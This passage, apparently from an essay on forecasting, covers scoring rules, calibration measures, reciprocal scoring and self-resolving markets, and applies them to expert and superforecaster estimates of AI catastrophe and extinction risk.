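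Both switching points follow from the weights. A user with a threshold below 0.25% would protect themselves on either forecast, and one with a threshold above 16.8% would do so on neither, so the choice of forecast matters only to users in between. If the true chance is q, a user with threshold t does better with the lower forecast if t is above q, and with the higher forecast if t is below q. The difference in their expected loss is the distance between t and q. The weighted sums of these losses are equal for the two forecasts when q is the weighted average of the thresholds between them. The Brier score weights those thresholds equally, so its switching point is the midpoint, 8.5%. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the low thresholds, so its switching point is lower, at 4.1%.

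Neither score is right for everyone. If the true chance is 6%, the regulator with a 4% threshold should require the safeguard. The lower forecast would lead it to skip the safeguard and lose an extra 1 per model on average, yet the Brier score ranks that forecast first. The logarithmic score ranks the forecasts correctly for this regulator, but only because the score's switching point happens to be close to 4%. If the safeguard cost 5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 10% and the Brier score would give the right ranking. The company with a 20% threshold would omit the safeguard on either forecast, so the ranking doesn't affect its decision.

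An organiser who knows the users can choose weights to suit them. If all the users have thresholds between 1% and 10%, the organiser could weight that range equally and give everything else no weight. The switching point would then be 5.5%, and at a true chance of 6% the higher forecast would narrowly win. The penalties for a forecast p come straight from the sum:

Penalty if the event does not happen = ∫ w(t) × t dt, from 0 to p

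Penalty if the event happens = ∫ w(t) × (1 − t) dt, from p to 1

Such a rule gives forecasters no reason to distinguish 0.01% from 0.9%, or 11% from 90%, because none of the users it covers would act differently. An organiser who also wants honest forecasts outside the range has to give every threshold some weight.

### Seeing which users a forecast serves

An organiser who does not know the users' thresholds can show the results for every threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposed a graph for this, called a Murphy diagram. The threshold runs along the bottom, and each forecaster's curve shows the average regret of a user who follows that forecaster, so a lower curve is better.

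The table gives some points on the two curves from the previous example, with a true chance of 6%. The regrets are totals over 1,000 decisions.

| User's threshold | Regret with the 0.25% forecast | Regret with the 16.8% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 59.4 | 9.4 |
| 4% | 57.6 | 37.6 |
| 6% | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 10% | 54.0 | 94.0 |
| 20% | 48.0 | 48.0 |

The curves coincide at both ends and cross at 6%. Users with thresholds between 0.25% and 6% do better with the higher forecast, and those with thresholds between 6% and 16.8% do better with the lower one.

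The same diagram shows why the narrow test scored better than the broad one. The broad test is better for users with thresholds between about 0.7% and 11%, and the narrow test is better for those with thresholds above 11%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the narrow test's advantage at thresholds such as 30%, 60% and 90% gives it the better score. Few people deciding on a precaution have thresholds that high.

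If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and on every proper scoring rule, and nobody needs to argue about weights. Dimitriadis and colleagues found both a clear winner and a real conflict when they compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares:

| Source of the forecasts | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
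| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | infinite |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 |

The American curve was below the Korean one throughout, so no user should have preferred the Korean forecasts to the American ones. The two scores ranked the Korean and Dublin forecasts differently. In the diagram, the Dublin forecasts were better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones were better for users with thresholds above 50%. A satellite operator with a cheap precaution, and therefore a low threshold, could have ignored the Brier ranking and used the Dublin forecasts.

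Curves estimated from real data are also uncertain. In an example about wind speeds, Ehm and colleagues drew a 95% confidence band around the difference between two curves, and a reader should look for such a band before concluding that one set of forecasts is better. For rare dangers, the part of the diagram that matters most to users with cheap precautions depends on the few cases in which the event happened.

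### Measuring whether users can trust the numbers

A regulator may care more about whether it can take a forecast of 5% at face value than about which forecaster is best. That depends on calibration, which is usually measured by expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency across groups of forecasts with similar stated probabilities, with larger groups counting more.

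A gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies does not always affect anyone's choice. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 40% on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the "40%" days and 80% of the "60%" days, so the expected calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because they would make the same choices with the corrected numbers. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30% does lose, because they carry it on all the "40%" days, when the true chance is only 20%.

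Two newer measures count the losses instead of the gaps. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) assume the forecaster does not know what the users stand to gain or lose. The U-calibration error is the most any user could lose by following the forecasts instead of the base rate (the overall frequency of the event), across all decisions with bounded payoffs.

Forecasts with a good Brier score can still have a large shortfall. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster correctly gives a 100% chance of rain on 20 rainy days and 0% on 20 dry days, but gives 49% on the other 30 rainy days and 51% on the other 30 dry days. The average Brier score is 0.156, much better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day. Yet someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice on 60 days, and would have been wrong on only 50 if they had never taken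 one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that forecasts tuned to a single scoring rule cannot protect every user, while well-calibrated forecasts can.

Hu and Wu set a higher standard. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain by replacing each forecast with the frequency that actually followed it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain on days that all turn out dry and a 75% chance on days that all turn out rainy. No user would do better with the base rate of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user who takes precautions whenever the chance of rain is above 20% takes them every day, and half of them are wasted. The user could avoid that waste by knowing that it never rains after a 25% forecast, so the Calibration Decision Loss is above zero.

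Expected calibration error, the older measure, still has some use as a bound. Hu and Wu prove that Calibration Decision Loss is at most twice this error and at least its square. If the error is 0.01, a user with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses at most 0.02 per decision by taking the forecasts at face value.

### Honest forecasts and small samples

It is unwise to reward tournament forecasters simply for low calibration error, as Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. In one of their examples, the true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds, and an honest forecaster reports each one exactly. No two forecasts are the same, so each group of events with the same forecast contains only one event, with a frequency of either 0% or 100%. The measured error is therefore at least one third, however many forecasts there are. A forecaster who always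 says 50% has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the forecaster's own average never worsened the score and often improved it.

For each possible cutoff, their alternative divides the forecasts into those above it and those below it. Within each group, it squares the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of forecasts, and averages the results over all cutoffs. If the events are independent, the expected error is the forecaster's real miscalibration plus an amount that the forecaster cannot change, so honest forecasts give the lowest expected error.

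Combining honesty with protection for every user is harder. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. U-calibration can reward these forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can simultaneously limit every user's losses, give a low error to a forecaster who says 50% for fair coin tosses, and always make honesty close to the best policy. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, and they offer a measure that works in that case. Organisers who pay for performance would be safer basing payments on a proper scoring rule and using calibration measures as a separate check.

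In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same set-up as the honest forecaster example to show that the Calibration Decision Loss measured on a sample can stay above one ninth for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, however large the sample, so an auditor could not use it to tell this forecaster from a bad one.

The obvious fix is to group similar forecasts, but the ranking of forecasters can then depend on how wide the groups are. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that truthful measures give more consistent rankings across group sizes. Ignoring small differences between forecasts is also risky. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain before every dry day and 49.99% before every rainy one. These forecasts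 are only 0.01 percentage points from perfect calibration, since saying 50% every day would achieve it, but anyone who acts on a 50% threshold is wrong every day.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but does need to know whether the risk is high enough to treat. The paper's Cutoff Calibration Error therefore measures the largest total difference between forecasts and outcomes over any range of forecasts. An auditor can estimate this error reliably from a sample. If it is low, users have little to gain from any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order.

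That leaves out corrections that change the order, as when a forecaster's "30%" events happen more often than their "40%" events. Bairaktari and colleagues also cover these, if users round each forecast to a grid before acting on it. In their experiments, Cutoff Calibration Error stopped tracking users' losses when the best correction changed the order, but their own measure still tracked them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (September 2026) offers another measure and shows theoretically that it is both testable and useful for decisions.

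These results help most when there are many outcomes. The sampling error of the better measures shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes. For the 38 questions that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, 1/√n is about 0.16. The exact error depends on the measure, but an error close to that size would be much larger than the difference between 1% and 4%, which is the kind of difference the regulator cares about.

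### The case for general accuracy

A general scoring rule is still useful even when a rule can be fitted to a decision, mainly because a published forecast has many users. A forecaster who works only for the regulator need only say whether the risk is above or below 4%, but that may not help a company with a threshold of 20%. Both can use an honest probability, and they can still use it if the price of the safeguard changes next year.

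Another reason is that people dispute the losses. In the earlier sensitivity analysis, plausible assumptions gave thresholds from 0.2% to 40%. An organiser who fits the scoring rule to one of these thresholds takes a side in that dispute, and one who chooses the rule after seeing the forecasts could pick the winner. In the example with a true chance of 6%, choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores would be enough to do so. Organisers can prevent this by announcing the rule before anyone submits a forecast.

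General scoring also keeps forecasters from steering decisions. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, but says 5% so that the regulator will require the safeguard. By the regulator's figures, requiring it raises the expected loss from 2 to 3. An insurer who believed the 5% forecast would charge at least 5 to cover damage that costs 2 on average. If the forecaster thinks the damage would be 400 rather than 100, they should say so. The threshold would then fall to 1%, and an honest 2% would justify the safeguard. If they raise the probability instead and the regulator also raises its estimate of the damage, the severity is counted twice.

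Mathematical results support a general standard for calibration more than for ranking forecasters. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that forecasts calibrated by the usual quadratic measure are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. Over a long run, users with any bounded payoffs can then safely treat the forecasts as actual probabilities. Rankings, however, can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on a different proper score.

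Scores for general accuracy also favor some decision thresholds over others. The Brier score puts seven eighths of its weight on thresholds above 12.5%, but the real users on Richardson's list, from raisin growers to road crews, all have thresholds at or below that level. People considering cheap precautions against AI disasters probably have low thresholds too. A sensible compromise is to reward forecasters with a strictly proper score announced in advance, ask them for exact probabilities, and publish a Murphy diagram so that each user can see how the forecasts perform at their own threshold. For rare catastrophes, the logarithmic score seems a better general rule than the Brier score, provided that forecasters can give meaningful answers at such low probabilities.

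### The need for outcomes

All of these scores and measures compare forecasts with what happened, so nobody can calculate them until the questions resolve. Once they do, a large disagreement can be settled quickly. If one of the two forecasters had given 0.25% and the other 16.8% on each of 38 independent questions, and none of the events had happened, that record would be nearly 1,000 times as likely under the lower forecasts as under the higher ones.

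Extinction forecasts can never be scored against 38 outcomes. The table of scores for those two forecasters therefore had to assume a true chance of 2%, 6% or 10%, and the true chance is what they disagree about. Even without outcomes, the threshold calculation can identify the users affected by the dispute, those with thresholds between 0.25% and 16.8%, but it can't determine which forecaster they should believe.

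## Scoring forecasters when the outcome will not be seen

An organiser who will never see an outcome can still score forecasters by comparing their answers. For example, a government that wants to know the chance of human extinction by 2100 can pay each forecaster for coming close to what other skilled people say, and settle the payments within days. Several methods use other people's answers in place of the missing outcome in this way, so each depends on assumptions about why those people answer as they do.

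### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another group of skilled forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed these rules:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same quantity.
3. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

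The prize depends only on predicting the other team's median, but the argument is that forecasters still have a reason to work out the true answer. A forecaster who knows the other team is skilled and hard-working should expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the median.

The paper's model assumes that each forecaster sees a noisy but unbiased clue about the truth, and that more effort gives a sharper clue. Forecasters care somewhat about being right and somewhat about the prize:

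Payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here f is the forecast, θ is the truth, m is the average forecast of the others, and α and π are the weights on truth and prize. The best forecast is a weighted average:

f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected value of m) / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks everyone else's clues are as unbiased as their own, the two estimates are equal and the forecaster loses nothing by being honest. A larger prize then encourages more effort, because a more precise clue brings the forecast closer to both targets.

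A forecaster's own estimate differs from their prediction of the other team's median when they expect the others to be wrong. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If they care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they report 3%. If they care only about the prize, they report 2%, and the organiser does not learn that their own estimate is 6%.

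### Lazy guesses and private knowledge

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also win without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, since anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The organiser does not know which number came from hard work.

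The proposed remedy is to include at least one forecaster who will research the question carefully whatever the others do, and to make sure the others know it. They can then match that forecaster's answer only by doing the research too. This removes the lazy equilibria, provided everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. That may be a reasonable assumption for next month's oil price, but it is a lot to assume about AI risk, where careful people reach very different answers.

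This scoring method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information the other team probably hasn't seen, such as an important article in an obscure language. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade their teammates, or the team's median will hardly move, so members of each team have to share information freely.

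To discourage slacking and collusion, the organiser can keep the teams anonymous, require visible contributions to the discussion and offer prizes for well-argued explanations. An experiment on a related method, peer prediction, suggests that these precautions are needed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes the experiment and reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. Online workers received a simple signal and were paid according to how their reports compared with other workers' reports. Over repeated rounds they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and became less truthful than workers on a flat fee. The experiment made gaming unusually easy, because the workers could see the possible payoffs and play many times. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

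### Testing reciprocal scoring on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether the method makes forecasts less accurate. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave impossible answers. The ten questions, which would resolve at the end of the month, covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the weather, earthquakes, oil and the stock market. Participants gave a best estimate (their 50th percentile) and four other percentiles for each question.

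The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, measured by a Brier-type score based on squared errors. They offered another group the same prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower numbers are better.

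| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On best estimates, scoring against outcomes improved on the control group by 0.19, and reciprocal scoring improved on it by 0.18. On all five percentiles, scoring against outcomes improved on the control group by 0.29 and reciprocal scoring did so by 0.19, a statistically significant difference between the two methods (p = 0.03).

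That gap may have little to do with how much the forecasters knew. The five-percentile measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges even when a wide range better reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. The typical range was narrower in the group scored against outcomes than in the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions, and equally wide on the other two.

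A bigger limitation is that the reciprocal group was predicting a panel unlike itself. Lehmann points out that its members were ordinary people who knew the panel was much better than they were, which gave them a stronger reason to aim for the truth. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on real outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality, but weaker evidence about how two expert panels would behave if they had only each other to predict.

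Lehmann also cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues on proxy scoring, a closely related method that compares each forecast with a combination of everyone's forecasts. Proxy scoring improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. That is encouraging for work on rare dangers, although the researchers could still check the outcomes of those events.

### Ranking 13 COVID-19 policies

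Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions that can never be resolved. In the summer of 2020, they asked two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They also asked, for each of 11 policies and two policy bundles, how many would die if the government immediately introduced it, with all else equal. They worded the questions this way because ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead about a policy's effect. The table shows the median estimates of deaths averted in 2020.

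| Policy | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
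| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The estimates are also coherent. Those for the three parts of the short-term bundle add up to 64,750 deaths averted, more than the 48,000 estimated for the whole bundle, as one would expect if masks help less when people are staying at home.

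Later research supports some of the ranking. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. Several other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. However, the hypothetical order they rated was stricter than many of the real ones.

The forecasts of total deaths, which did resolve, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September, more than the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000. An error like this can leave a ranking of policies unchanged, but it might change the result of a cost-benefit calculation, since a policy that prevents a given share of deaths saves more lives in a worse epidemic.

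Most of the forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

### Markets that settle themselves

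Another approach is to score each forecaster against someone who knows more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market has a small chance of closing. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome, because the last forecaster has seen all the others.

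Forecasters earn money for moving the market towards that final forecast. If q₀ is the forecast they found, q is the one they left and r is the final one, then:

Payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 10% earns 0.036 if the market closes at 12% and loses 0.017 if it closes at 5%. If everyone repeats the same number, each new forecast q equals the previous forecast q₀ and the payment is zero, which removes most of the incentive to make a lazy guess.

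Forecasters might still exaggerate to pull the final forecast toward their own. The market therefore pays the last k forecasters a flat fee and uses the formula only for those who came earlier. At least k people then add information after each forecaster paid by the formula, which dilutes that forecaster's influence on the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if k is large enough, forecasters do best by being honest when they expect everyone else to be.

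How large k must be depends on how much each person knows. Suppose each forecaster has one independent clue, and the organiser wants to guarantee that nobody can expect the final forecast to differ from their own honest belief by more than one percentage point. By the paper's bound, 21 later forecasters are enough if each clue is right 80% of the time, and 149 are enough if each is right 60% of the time. Clues about extinction by 2100 are probably weak, and they are hardly independent, since many forecasters will have read the same few arguments.

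The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities and updates on new information in a perfectly rational way. Srinivasan and colleagues call tests with real people the most important next step.

### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person for their own answer to a multiple-choice question and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

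Score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

Forecasters also earn points for accurately predicting the share of people who give each answer. Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 3%. If 30% of people say yes but the average prediction was 20%, a "yes" earns 0.41 points and a "no" loses 0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 3% will tend to expect more "yes" answers than other people do, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction.

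In its original form, the method requires many respondents with the same prior, and it does not work for open-ended probabilities. It is also hard to explain, so most experimenters have just told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people who had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. A group told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%. The result shows the effect of that promise, but it is not evidence that people respond to the formula itself, because the experimenters did not explain it.

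### What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for good forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and the reciprocal score depended on their predictions of others' forecasts. A participant could give 6% as their own forecast and predict 2% for everyone else without lowering their score, but the score did not directly reward care in reaching the 6%.

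Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median estimates of AI risk. Catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88 people) | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
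| All AI specialists (about 30) | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (16) | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI specialists with the best reciprocal scores (5) | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say the two groups' failure to persuade each other would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence rationally. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk that an outcome would embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. That pattern also fits people who sincerely expect the danger to come later.

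The deadlock counts against using self-resolving markets on this topic. Rational people who start from the same prior and keep exchanging forecasts must eventually agree, but these people did not.

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of risk. If that skill reflects good judgement, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But there are other explanations. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about the risk. The sample was also small, with only five specialists in the group with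 the best scores.

### What the AI results say about each camp

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on the tournament's four resolved AI benchmarks.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
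| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models drove all four of these events, so they were not independent. If they count as a single surprise, it was between 2 and 4 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Treating the events as independent would raise the ratio to about 65 for the full set of results.

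Someone who trusted the two camps equally before the results came in would average their extinction estimates and get 1.7%. A ratio of 3 in the specialists' favour would raise that to 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 would raise it to 3.0%. Even these increases assume that being right about benchmarks carries over fully to being right about extinction.

There is good reason to doubt that it does. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that condition. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. These increases are approximate because the survey did not define extinction as the tournament had. By their own estimates, superforecasters should therefore worry more if progress is faster, but the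 specialists' median would still be six times theirs.

Much of that gap comes from disagreement about what advanced AI would do. The sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. The worried participants argued that AI could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of, and might need to succeed only once. A score on a mathematics benchmark does little to settle that argument.

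The specialists' lead may also come partly from a general expectation that technology will advance quickly. On climate technology, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

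Even if the benchmark results favour the specialists on the pace of AI progress, they are not enough to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that they may reward people for sharing an error. Suppose each forecast is the truth plus an error that everyone shares plus a personal error:

Forecast = truth + shared error + personal error

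Subtracting one forecast from another cancels both the truth and the error the forecasters share, leaving only the difference between their individual errors. If the true risk is 3% and every forecaster says 1%, they all get perfect reciprocal scores.

The Olympiad question shows how this could happen. Suppose one forecaster had given AI a 40% chance of gold by July 2025 and another had given it 2%. Reciprocal scoring, using squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, would have given the first a penalty of 0.14 and the second almost none. But AI did win gold, so their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.36 and 0.96. Reciprocal scoring would have favoured the less accurate forecaster, and nobody could have known this during the three years before the outcome.

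In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that predicting opinions is a less solid test than predicting events, and they call reciprocal scores a "silver-standard" measure. They would trust these scores only if the scores reduce noise and bias or help predict real outcomes. To check this, they propose "shadowing", in which forecasters answer every resolvable question twice, once about the event and once about what the other team will say. If people who predict the other team well also predict events well, organisers have some reason to use reciprocal scores where no event can be checked.

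The checks so far are mildly encouraging for short-run questions. Accuracy was similar under both kinds of reward in the 2021 experiment, and Hadshar reports evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy. But although forecasters with high reciprocal scores give lower risk estimates, the most accurate forecasters in the tournament did not. This suggests that high reciprocal scorers' lower estimates are more plausibly explained by familiarity with other forecasters than by greater accuracy.

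Shadowing also tests the method on questions where shared error is least likely to persist. The market constantly corrects people who forecast oil prices, but people who forecast extinction get no such correction and may all rely on the same few arguments for decades. The 2030 questions will allow a longer test. On the question about Bostrom and artificial general intelligence, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of yes and specialists gave 9%. Good results on such questions would make reciprocal scores more credible for 2040 and, to a somewhat lesser extent, for 2100.

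### Effort, honesty and relevance

The best argument for these methods is that they get people to work harder. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues that Lehmann describes, participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the chosen box. People with a stake in the real answer did the most extra tasks. People betting on each other's answers did fewer, but more than people with no incentive. The extra effort made guesses more accurate.

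Lehmann nevertheless calls the evidence for this family of methods "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them in policy. That seems too strict for questions about extinction, where the usual alternative is to pay experts a flat fee or nothing and rely on them to think hard. A government could reasonably use reciprocal scoring to encourage effort, as long as it also asks for each person's own estimate and does not treat a high score as proof that the estimate is right.

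A score also doesn't show whether the forecast matters to a choice. In the tournament's surveys, participants divided an extra $10,000 among different risks to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction from AI differed about eightfold and superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe roughly twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything, superforecasters put nuclear risk first in their final answers. The disagreement over AI risk didn't change which risk should get the largest share of the extra $10,000, but it could have mattered a great deal to a government drawing up a budget from scratch. The forecasters' reciprocal scores would have been the same for both decisions.

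## Choosing forecasting questions that would change minds

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use it, but it will be clear within a few years whether some events that would make extinction more or less likely have happened. Indicator questions are about these events, so they resolve soon and their answers would shift the probability of extinction. Good indicator questions are hard to find. Forecasting websites have hundreds of AI questions that resolve soon, but the answers to most of them would probably not change people's estimates of extinction risk.

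### Asking people what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better questions. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked what event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise that probability a lot. The interviewer then repeated the second question for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and each branch leads to a new probability of extinction.

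Few suggestions were specific enough to use as forecasting questions. One person imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important part of life. The researchers turned this into a question that would resolve "yes" if any one of five conditions was met by 2030. For example, AI systems could cut off 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, or stop 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national election.

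The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to forecast carefully. To narrow them down, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five people who knew the specialists' views well stood in for the specialists. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction if the answer was "yes". Eleven specialists did the same for three or six questions each. The careful surveys covered 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

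### Measuring how much an answer would tell someone

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. They give an indicator a 35% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to 15.7% if it does not:

P(catastrophe if no) = (P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes)) / (1 − P(yes))

The researchers measure how much uncertainty the answer would remove. For a probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

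H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The information in a question is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

Information = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(if yes) + P(no) × H(if no)]

In the example, uncertainty is 0.722 bits now and would average 0.707 bits afterwards, so the question is worth about 0.015 bits. This is also the amount by which the person expects the answer to improve their logarithmic score, with logarithms to base 2. (The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses base 10, so readers must multiply its results by 3.32 to get bits.)

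Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million has very little uncertainty to remove, so they can't gain many bits from any question. To compare people, McCaslin and colleagues divide the bits each person gains from a question by H(now), the number they would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The 0.015 bits in the example are 2.1% of that maximum.

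### Which questions scored well

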